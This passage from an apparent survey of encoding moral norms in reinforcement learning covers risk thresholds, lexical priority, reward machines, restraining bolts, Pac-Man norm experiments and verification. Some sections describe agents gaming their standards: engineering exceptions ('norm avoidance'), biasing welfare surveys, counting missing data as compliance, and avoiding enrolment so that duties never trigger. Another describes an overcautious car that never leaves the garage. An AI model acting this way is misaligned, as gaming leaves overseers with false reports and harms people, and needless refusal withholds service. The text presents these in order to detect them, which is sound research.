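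One answer is to set a threshold for acceptable risk. Jackson and Smith object that two acts can then each be permissible alone but impermissible together. For example, suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and two such skiers each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The risk of shooting either one is below the threshold, but shooting both carries a 7.8 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person.

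Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends this objection to every theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. He thinks the alternatives to a threshold are no better. If the prohibition applies whenever the risk is above 0, it rules out almost everything. For example, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid all actions, because any action might break a forgotten promise. If the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. Encodings that remove every risky action have the first problem, and those that set a limit on the chance of a breach are open to Jackson and Smith's objection.

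Huemer argues that if a defender of thresholds applied them to whole series of acts, a large country could have almost no criminal justice system. Suppose the threshold is a 5 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one thousandth of that, or 0.005 per cent. After little more than 1,000 convictions at that limit, the chance of at least one mistake would still exceed 5 per cent.

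If each jury counts only its own record, defendants face different standards. One jury may need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt, while another that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence must be 99 per cent sure. Similarly, an agent with a yearly risk allowance has less of it left in December if it took risks in March. This is consistent, since the limit applies to the whole policy, but it may be hard to justify to someone who needs help in December.

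Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. The risk to one skier gives the other no extra ground for complaint, so the two risks are not added together. For the support programme, this means limiting each person's risk of falling below 3 rather than the risk that at least one person does.

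Huemer points out that the original problem returns when both acts endanger the same person. He thinks such cases are rarer, but they are normal in the support programme, where the agent makes a decision about the same person every month. The designer still has to specify the period over which each person's risk adds up.

His other objection concerns how many people are at risk. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways:

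- shoot one person who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant
- bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are innocent
- destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants

Only the shooting exceeds the limit for an individual, so the rule forbids the option that endangers one person and allows one that is certain to kill a million. Likewise, a 10 per cent cap on each person's risk would allow a programme to choose a tenth of its clients by lottery and let them all fall below 3. A designer who uses such a cap should also limit the expected number of breaches.

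Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to happen has a finite weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. This is how an expected penalty works, so enough output can always justify some risk of a breach.

### Strict priority and the car that stays in the garage

Some designers won't accept that trade, but an infinite penalty doesn't help them, because it can't rank options that all carry some risk. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025; not Jackson's co-author) describes a doctor who must treat a fatal disease with one of three drugs, whose chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in 100 million. With an infinite penalty for death, the doctor may choose any of them.

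Strict priority, which philosophers call lexical priority, scores the two goals separately and uses the less important goal's score only to break ties. If avoiding deaths takes priority over avoiding headaches, the three drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor should choose the third.

But strict priority also makes the smallest reduction in the main risk outweigh everything else. Driving to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident, so strict priority forbids the trip however many headaches it would cure. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose highest priority is avoiding collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because any journey carries some risk and staying put carries none. If each extra point of welfare made a shock slightly less dangerous, a support programme with strict priority for the floor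 would keep supporting someone at 9 and produce nothing.

If the designer gives the floor strict priority and requires it to hold "always", but no policy can avoid a constant risk of breaching it, every policy scores 0 on the floor. Because the policies tie, the agent chooses whichever produces the most output, and the floor has no influence on its behaviour despite having absolute priority.

Smith's fix is to ignore risks below some small threshold, an idea he takes from Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018). But the result may depend on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose a pile of 10 million headache pills contains ten poisoned ones, and the agent ignores risks below one in 5 million. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million and the agent ignores all ten, but if they count together, the risk is one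 in a million and the agent must take it into account.

Dividing a risk into months causes the same problem. An agent that ignores monthly risks below 0.2 per cent will ignore the steady plan's 0.1 per cent every month, even though that risk adds up to a 63 per cent chance of a breach over 1,000 months. Smith proposes judging which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than by its probability. A learning agent normally estimates only probabilities, so the designer would have to supply the measure of abnormality.

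In reinforcement learning, designers usually soften strict priority with a threshold or a slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the example of a requirement to arrive within 30 minutes (a threshold) or to take at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible trip (a slack). With a threshold τ, the agent compares min(score, τ), so all scores at or above τ count as equal.

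Suppose the main score is the chance of a breach-free year, and the steady plan has the best available score, 98.8 per cent, while the early-risk plan has 96.5. Both plans meet a threshold of 95 per cent, so the agent chooses between them on output. A slack of two percentage points excludes the early-risk plan, which is 2.3 points below the best. Slack is measured from the best available score, so if every available plan gets worse, it admits worse plans too. A fixed threshold is therefore closer to a minimum standard. If no plan reaches it, the agent still chooses the one that comes closest.

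Agents have difficulty learning these orderings. The usual adaptation of Q-learning is not guaranteed to find the right policy, and Tercan and Prabhu found that it fails on a common kind of task, in which the agent must reach a goal and the less important objectives concern its route. They propose adjusting the policy directly instead. They also note that a designer can solve a series of constrained problems, adding one threshold at a time in order of importance until no policy can meet them all.

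### Duties after a breach, exceptions and conflicts

If some breaches are unavoidable, the standard also has to cover what the agent should do after one. "Never below 3" might include a contrary-to-duty obligation to support anyone who has just fallen below 3. The designer needs to penalise both the fall and any failure to provide that support. An agent penalised only for failing to provide support can let people fall and then support them. If only the fall is penalised, the agent will provide support only when that helps it avoid further penalties.

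Exceptions also make standards harder to apply. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits a right turn if it is safe. To apply the rule, software also needs definitions stating that turning right counts as proceeding and that, for example, moving within a metre of another object is unsafe. Neufeld uses a separate program, called a normative supervisor, to check whether an action complies with all the norms together. If no action complies, the supervisor can recommend the one that violates them least.

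Linear temporal logic has no direct way to represent such norms. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proves that no LTL operator can state an obligation as such. The argument, which first appeared in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022), goes as follows:

1. Suppose an LTL formula could mean "p is obligatory", and that it was true on exactly the paths that comply with the obligation.
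2. Take a path that complies. The formula is true on this path.
3. The negation of the formula means "p is not obligatory". That is a permission, and no path can violate a permission.
4. The same path therefore complies with the negation too, so the negation should also be true.
5. A formula and its negation can't both be true on the same path, so no such formula exists.

The proof assumes that truth and compliance match for permissions as well as for obligations. LTL can still describe compliant paths. For example, "If q, then p is obligatory" becomes G(q → p), meaning that p holds whenever q does.

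With this approach, the designer has to write every exception into the norm's conditions. If an operation excuses a low month, "always ok" becomes G(¬operation → ok). If a duty to support anyone below 3 takes priority over a spending freeze, the freeze must apply only when nobody is below 3. Each new norm may therefore require changes to the old ones.

Neufeld gives an algorithm that does this automatically. It goes through every combination of labels, uses a theorem prover to find those that violate the norms, and writes a formula that excludes them. With 20 labels, that means checking more than a million combinations. The formula becomes permanently false after one unavoidable violation, so it can no longer guide the agent.

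### Computing penalties from a ranking

Normative restraining bolts avoid this problem by giving each norm its own violation formula and penalty, and by resetting after each violation. When norms conflict, the relative sizes of the penalties determine which one the agent obeys, so the designer has to choose them carefully. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, which calculate the penalties from a ranking of the norms:

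1. The designer ranks the norms, and the agent's own task comes last.
2. Software treats each norm as a separate objective, which is to minimise the discounted number of violations.
3. A planning method called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties.
4. From these, the software picks the policy with the fewest violations of the top norm, breaking ties by the next norm, and so on.
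5. A linear program finds the smallest penalties that make this policy the best one.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a best policy under a ranking always exists, even when no policy is optimal for every norm at once. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward can't generally reproduce strict priority, because the penalties only have to put the right policy first in one environment and can leave the other policies in the wrong order.

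In a test of the method on the travelling merchant, the top norm was to reach the market before sunset and the second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market went through a dangerous area. Given only the second norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out, much like the car in the garage. Given both norms, ranked in that order, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided a second dangerous area, even though that meant collecting less.

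The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline was the more important norm. A penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, so its size doesn't show how important the norm is. Anyone who checks an encoding by comparing penalties could easily get the ranking wrong.

The method also lets a designer suspend a norm without retraining the agent, because the agent keeps separate value estimates for each norm. In one test, a permission to take wood took effect after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the prohibition again.

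The main drawback is the amount of computation needed to calculate the penalties. Calculating them for the two conflicting norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the merchant's world is small. In the worst case, the number of policies to consider is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The recovery standard from earlier has 20 reachable pairs and two actions, so there are about a million possible policies. With 40 pairs, there would be about a trillion.

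### The Pac-Man experiments

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a search, so that they could use restraining bolts with neural networks. They tested this in a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player earns points by eating food pellets and winning the game. After eating a special pellet, the player can also eat ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers combined four norms:

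- **Vegan:** never eat a ghost.
- **Permission:** eating a blue ghost is allowed. Together with the vegan norm, this makes a "vegetarian" agent.
- **Hungry:** eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- **Pause:** after eating a ghost, give up a turn. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation when the vegan norm also applies.

The experiments used two standard learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The table gives averages over 20 trained policies, each tested on 10,000 games.

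| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | DQN | 3.71 vegan, 0.65 hungry | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.41 hungry, 0.09 vegan | 18% | 44 |
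| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 0.04 hungry, 1.03 vegan | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | 0.17 hungry, 0.21 vegetarian | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | 0.05 hungry, 0.40 vegetarian | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan and pause | PPO | 0.03 hungry, 1.10 vegan, 0.003 pause | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan norm alone was easy to learn, although even the better agent broke it about once in 200 games. The vegetarian PPO agent broke its norm less often than the DQN agent did, but it also used the permission less, eating 0.7 blue ghosts a game compared with 1.9 for the DQN agent. The researchers suspect that the PPO agent had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

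The hungry and vegan norms conflict directly. Since the hungry norm ranks higher, the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost per game, and PPO came close to this. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6 per cent of games, and in 1.6 per cent it ate one after missing the deadline. DQN handled the conflict badly and won only 18 per cent of its games. PPO almost always met the contrary-to-duty obligation to pause after eating a ghost, failing about three times per 1,000 ghosts eaten.

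Agents that learned from images of the game instead of a list of its features also obeyed the vegan norm. But training failed when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted, because the penalty for not eating a ghost came long after the decisions that led to it.

To find the penalties, the researchers tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five policies for each combination. At 20 million training steps, one policy takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a full search takes about 2,500 core-hours. They scored each combination by

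score/maximum score + Σ bʳ · (1 − violations/maximum violations)

where the sum runs over the norms and r is a norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. A very large b gives strict priority. A smaller b lets a big improvement on a lower norm justify a small loss on a higher one.

For example, suppose the support programme ranks the floor (r = 2) above a recovery duty (r = 1), and two policies produce equal output. One policy scores 99.9 per cent on the floor and 50 per cent on recovery, while the other scores 99 per cent on both. The second policy wins only if b is below about 54.

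Neufeld and colleagues found that raising b, which moves the ranking closer to strict priority, reduced violations of the hungry norm only slightly but made violations of the vegetarian norm much more common. They used b = 10 for their searches and estimated the results for other values from the same 100 trials, so a new search at another value might find better penalties.

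## Checking the encoding and knowing what it leaves out

The Pac-Man researchers could count violations exactly, because the game records every ghost the player eats. A welfare programme has no such record. Its designer has to check that the machine classifies each history correctly, that the trained policy complies, and that the labels match people's real condition. However well the designer builds these encodings, they also can't express some standards.

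### Histories with agreed verdicts

The first check doesn't need an agent. People who understand the standard write short histories, agree on a verdict for each, and run them through the machine. For tasks that can succeed or fail, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct result as follows. The machine must finish in its accepting state if the task has succeeded, in its rejecting state if the task has failed for good, and in neither if the outcome is still open. Open histories are easy to forget, but they show whether a machine reports a breach too early.

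For "never three months running below 3", with a penalty for every further low month until the person recovers, a useful set is:

| Monthly welfare | Agreed breaches | Mistake it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | The label treats 3 as low |
| 4, 2, 2 | 0 | The machine reports a breach a month early |
| 2, 2, 3, 2 | 0 | The counter doesn't reset after a good month |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | The machine skips the first month's label |
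| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | The machine stops, or returns to its start, after a breach |
| 2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | The machine stays in breach after a recovery |

The histories also have to be long enough. "At most two low months in any twelve" and "at most two low months ever" produce the same result on every history of up to twelve months. They can first differ in month 13, for example if months 1, 2 and 13 are low. If two machines with m and n states ever differ on whether a history ends in breach, they differ on some history of at most m + n − 2 steps. For two four-state machines that is six months, and software can try all 64 six-month patterns of low and good months. For larger machines, software can compare the states directly.

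### Triggers that never occur and exceptions that occur too often

A policy may comply with a conditional standard only because the trigger never occurs. To check for this, the designer can replace the duty with something impossible and test whether the policy still complies. For "whenever low, recover by the following month", this replacement reduces the standard to "never low". If the policy satisfies that too, the duty to recover never came into force.

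Suppose the standard is "From enrolment until discharge, keep welfare at 3 or more", and a check finds no violations. Perhaps nobody fell below 3, but it may also be that a misspelt label prevented enrolment from being detected, or that the agent avoids enrolling people. The standard is also easy to satisfy if the programme enrols only people at 9 or 10. The designer should therefore compare how often the trigger, enrolment, occurs under the trained policy with how often it occurs under a policy that ignores the standard.

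Exceptions allow the opposite trick. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent brings about an exception so that a norm no longer applies. For example, some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners could go outside. In one Pac-Man example, the player may not eat ghosts unless it is next to an orange one, an exception meant for self-protection. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Similarly, if an operation excuses a low month, the support programme could book an operation whenever it expects a low month. Hand-made histories won't reveal this, because the machine applies the rule to each of them exactly as written.

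Alcaraz has the agent learn how likely each action is to suspend the norm. The agent counts as responsible for the exception if it chose an action that made suspension more likely than some available alternative. By this test alone, a programme would also be at fault for arranging an operation that someone needed, so the definition of norm avoidance also includes whether the agent had another compliant way to reach its goal. A simpler check is to train one agent with the floor and one without. If the agent with the floor arranges far more operations, someone should look at why.

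### Computing the chance of compliance

Once training has fixed the policy, a model checker can calculate the exact probability of compliance on the product MDP. Let xₙ(s, u) be the chance of getting through n more months without a breach, starting from world state s and machine state u. Then

xₙ(s, u) = Σ p(s′ | s, π(s, u)) · xₙ₋₁(s′, u′)

where u′ is the machine state after the move. The value is 0 in the breach state, and otherwise 1 when no months remain.

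The table applies this to the rule against three low months in a row, for someone who starts at 3 and stays in the support programme for twelve months. The reward is 1 for each month of other output, with a penalty of 5 for the first breach and no discounting.

| Policy | Expected output | Chance of a breach | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support at 3 or below | 6.45 | 0% | 6.45 |
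| Support at 2 or below | 7.16 | 14.0% | 6.47 |

The reward ranks the second policy slightly higher, so an agent choosing between the two would take a 14 per cent risk, and its training curve would look fine. A penalty of 6 reverses the ranking.

The designer should repeat the calculation with different transition probabilities, because the result is only as accurate as the model. If support works with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the second policy's risk rises to 28.8 per cent.

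### When the labels are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the label "low" is correct, which makes the labelling function the weakest link. Even an accurate sensor can be unreliable about rare events. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a robot has a sensor that detects coffee machines. It is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not a machine is present, but only 2 of the 108 squares contain one. When the sensor fires, the chance that the robot has really found a coffee machine is

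(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 65 per cent

A permanent breach state makes such errors worse, because one wrong label is never undone. If each good month has a 1 per cent chance of being labelled "low", independently of the others, then after ten years an every-month floor will have recorded a breach for 70 per cent of the people who never fell below 3.

One remedy is to track a belief, meaning a probability for each machine state, instead of assuming that the latest label is right. Parac and colleagues use beliefs both to learn reward machines and to train agents with them. On simple tasks, their agents did about as well as agents given a correct hand-written machine, even when only 80 per cent of detections of the first required event were genuine. At the same noise level, agents reliably learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much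 worse with five because error-free examples became too rare.

In one test with several noisy sensors, the learned machine beat the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, every step added a small probability that the task was already complete, and these added up until runs ended early. The probability assigned to a permanent breach state could build up the same way.

The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each run succeeded. A supervisor can often see whether a robot delivered the coffee, but a welfare programme may have no better evidence than the labels. Repeated measurement doesn't help much if the errors repeat, for example because someone hides hardship from a caseworker every month.

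### Machines and labels from language and images

Language models can now write the reward machine, and vision models can supply its labels. *RM-VLM* tested both uses with the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B on twelve tasks, each described in a short written command. One command was to collect three coloured balls in a set order without picking up any box.

When the model had to invent the named conditions as well as the machine, 114 of 120 machines matched an expert's version on sequences of up to 15 labels. The other six were malformed, for example because one label led to two different states, but software can catch such faults. When the model was given the expert's conditions, all 120 matched. The model wrote a small machine for each part of the task, and software then combined them. When it instead wrote one machine for the whole task, it failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps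 could be done in several orders.

These commands have fairly clear meanings, but "Never let this person's welfare fall below 3" leaves open whether surpluses carry over and what happens after a breach. A model's translation of it will include some answer to both questions, so a designer should test a generated machine on the same agreed histories as a hand-written one.

The accuracy of the image labels varied far more:

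| Condition | Accuracy of the label |
| --- | --- |
| All conditions in a simple grid world | 99.6% |
| Robot scene: cube is in the drawer | 99.3% |
| Robot scene: drawer is unlocked | 98.3% |
| Robot scene: drawer is open | 74.6% |
| Robot scene: window is fully open | 59.0% |

The window was fully open in only 36 per cent of images, so always answering "no" would have been right 64 per cent of the time. Accuracy can also look too good when events are rare. In a third environment, each labelled event happened in about 1 per cent of images, so a label that never fired would have been about 99 per cent accurate. For a floor, it is more useful than accuracy to measure what share of low months the label detects and what share of its alarms are genuine.

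Agents trained with the image labels managed to close and lock the drawer and window in 53 per cent of runs, against 97 per cent for agents trained with true labels. But on the task of opening both, agents that used belief tracking succeeded in 98 per cent of runs, the same as with true labels, while agents that treated every label as correct succeeded in 59 per cent. These experiments used the experts' machines, so they don't measure the combined effect of errors in the machine and in the labels.

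### Acting on the measurement

An agent that can influence the measurement has an incentive to bias it in its own favour, so errors may not be random. Suppose the programme measures welfare with a monthly survey. The agent could send the survey just after payday, or make it hard for people in trouble to respond. The reward machine would then receive "ok" every month and the model checker would report full compliance, regardless of how people were faring.

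Agents can often exploit how an encoding handles missing data. *RM-VLM* instructed its vision model to assume that the cube was inside the drawer if it was not visible. Under that rule, hiding the cube anywhere would count as putting it away. The agents don't seem to have exploited this, since they did as well on that task as agents with true labels. But a welfare programme that treats a missing survey as "ok" also gives its agent an opportunity to meet the standard by causing surveys to go missing.

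A designer can treat missing months as low, though this may count people who have moved away. A better safeguard is a second measure, such as unannounced interviews with a random sample, that doesn't affect the reward and can't be influenced by the agent. If survey scores rise during training and interview scores don't, the agent has probably learned to raise survey scores without improving what they are meant to measure.

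### What the agent could have done

Some standards concern what could happen, which a record of events may not show. Suppose the programme spends its emergency reserve while everyone's welfare is at 5, and by luck nobody needs it. The welfare record is the same as if the programme had kept the reserve, but for a time the programme could not have helped anyone whose welfare fell.

Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal. Their main example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which doesn't require the agent to ever return. Linear temporal logic can't express this because its formulas describe only what happens along one path, but computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it can also express that some path exists. The CTL formula AG EF start means that at every point on every path, some continuation leads back to the start.

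They prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but no single reward can express the task in all environments, except in trivial cases. Suppose the support programme must always be able to bring a person back to 3 within two months. Support adds at most one point a month, so this is possible from 1 but not from 0, and a penalty for reaching 0 encodes the standard. If support could add two points a month, recovery from 0 would be possible and the same penalty would be wrong.

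The designer can calculate which states allow recovery and label them, but this requires knowing which transitions can occur. Skalse and Abate think modal tasks are worth the effort partly because simulators are imperfect. An agent that avoids states from which harm could quickly follow has some margin of safety if the real environment is more dangerous than the simulated one.

### Standards for policies and unlimited futures

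A limit on the chance of a breach applies to a policy as a whole. One person's record can't show whether the programme met the limit, because even a policy with a 50 per cent risk of a breach can produce a clean record.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the standard requires at least a 90 per cent chance of compliance and counts any higher chance as no better. No way of scoring complete histories can express this standard, even with unlimited memory. If compliant histories score more than the others, a policy with a 95 per cent chance of compliance scores more on average than one with 90 per cent. If they score the same, all policies tie. To express the standard, the designer has to apply a cut-off after averaging over the histories.

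A machine with finite memory cannot check a true long-run average either, but for a different reason. Suppose a machine with 100 states accepted exactly the paths with a long-run average welfare of at least 3. It would accept a path that alternates for ever between 101 months at 6 and 101 months at 0, since the average is 3. With only 100 states, it must enter some state twice during each spell at 0. If each of those spells were extended so that the machine went round that loop once more, the machine would still accept the path, even though the average would now be below 3. The same argument applies to any larger finite machine, using longer spells.

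### No formalism expresses everything

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. They settle all 289 ordered pairs, and several of the results matter for floors:

| Way of stating the objective | A ranking it can't express |
| --- | --- |
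| Discounted reward machine | Any lasting risk of permanent collapse, however small, is as bad as certain collapse |
| LTL | No breach is better than one, and one is better than four, when all three outcomes are certain |
| Long-run average of a Markov reward | Good months throughout are better than two low years followed by good months for ever |
| Any score for complete histories | A 90% chance of compliance is better than 80%, but 95% is no better than 90% |
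| Any single number for each policy | Some rankings with strict priority for welfare over output |

The first row follows from continuity, since a tiny change in a policy changes its discounted return only slightly but can make a long-run average or the probability of satisfying an LTL formula jump. The second row follows because a formula is either true or false of a history, which gives only two levels.

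The last row goes further than the earlier result that no Markov reward can reproduce strict priority. If welfare can take any value in a range and output still matters at each value, every welfare level needs its own separate interval of numbers, and the number line can't contain that many separate intervals.

The most expressive formalisms in the comparison are probably too hard to optimise in general. One of them lets the designer combine several expected returns in any way, but its full expressive power may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would be 242 rewards for the support programme. The comparison is also limited to policies that depend only on the current state, and some of its results don't carry over to policies with memory.

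### Ties and vague thresholds

When two options both meet the floor, any other term in the reward, however small, determines which one the agent picks. If no other term rewards extra welfare, an output bonus of 0.001 can lower everyone to 3 just as a bonus of 1 can. Bonuses added only to speed up training can also break ties. The designer can test for this by offering the trained agent pairs of options that both meet the floor and checking whether it consistently picks the one with lower welfare.

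Many real thresholds are also vague, with no exact point where "enough" begins, but the label "low" requires one. Quantitative labels replace that point with a slope, whose end points must be just as exact. A practical check is to train the agent with thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 and compare the three versions. The vagueness does no harm in cases where they all make the same decision, and a person may be better placed to decide the rest.

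### Matching behaviour and holding a standard

A label can record that the programme supported someone, but not why. Knoks and Slavkovik apply metanormative theory, the philosophical study of the structure of norms in general, to agents of this kind. They consider whether a response is fitting, as well as whether it is right or wrong, good or bad. Donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but donating the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes is not.

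Some critics doubt that rewards can serve as reasons. An ordinary reward attaches one number to an action, but there are often several reasons for and against the action, and reasons of different kinds can't always be added up. A penalty of 20 for a low month doesn't show how much is for the person's suffering and how much is for a broken promise. Using several rewards helps, but if the designer ranks them in a fixed order, one consideration always outweighs another, whereas most philosophers think their relative importance depends on the situation. The same objection applies to the fixed rankings in ordered restraining bolts, except where the designer has written in a permission.

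Knoks and Slavkovik also think an agent's behaviour can be called moral only if there is a separate moral reward to judge it by. They criticise a 2019 Pac-Man agent by Noothigattu and colleagues that learned from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts, because its learned rewards mixed moral penalties with points for playing well. By this test, a reward of output minus a penalty for low months is also unclear. Giving the floor its own machine, as Alechina and Logan recommend, at least provides something to judge the agent by.

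Compliance can also be incidental. Suppose one agent supports people at 4 or below because it has a model of the programme and plans to avoid low months. Another produces an identical record because it is rewarded for copying a caseworker. If support becomes less effective and the first agent's model is updated, it may start helping people at 5, while the second will carry on as before. Testing both agents under changed conditions can therefore reveal a difference that matters to the people they serve, whether or not either agent holds a standard in the philosophical sense.

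For some purposes that sense isn't needed. Knoks and Slavkovik adopt Floridi and Sanders's definition, under which anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent. They treat it as a stipulation that is useful because even very simple agents can harm people.

They also distinguish two questions that an explanation may have to answer. The first is why an action was right. An encoding can often help with this, for example by showing that the person had been low for two months and that a third would have been a breach. The second is why months below 3 count against a policy at all. No state of the machine contains that answer, which has to come from a moral theory, such as the sufficientarian case for a minimum.
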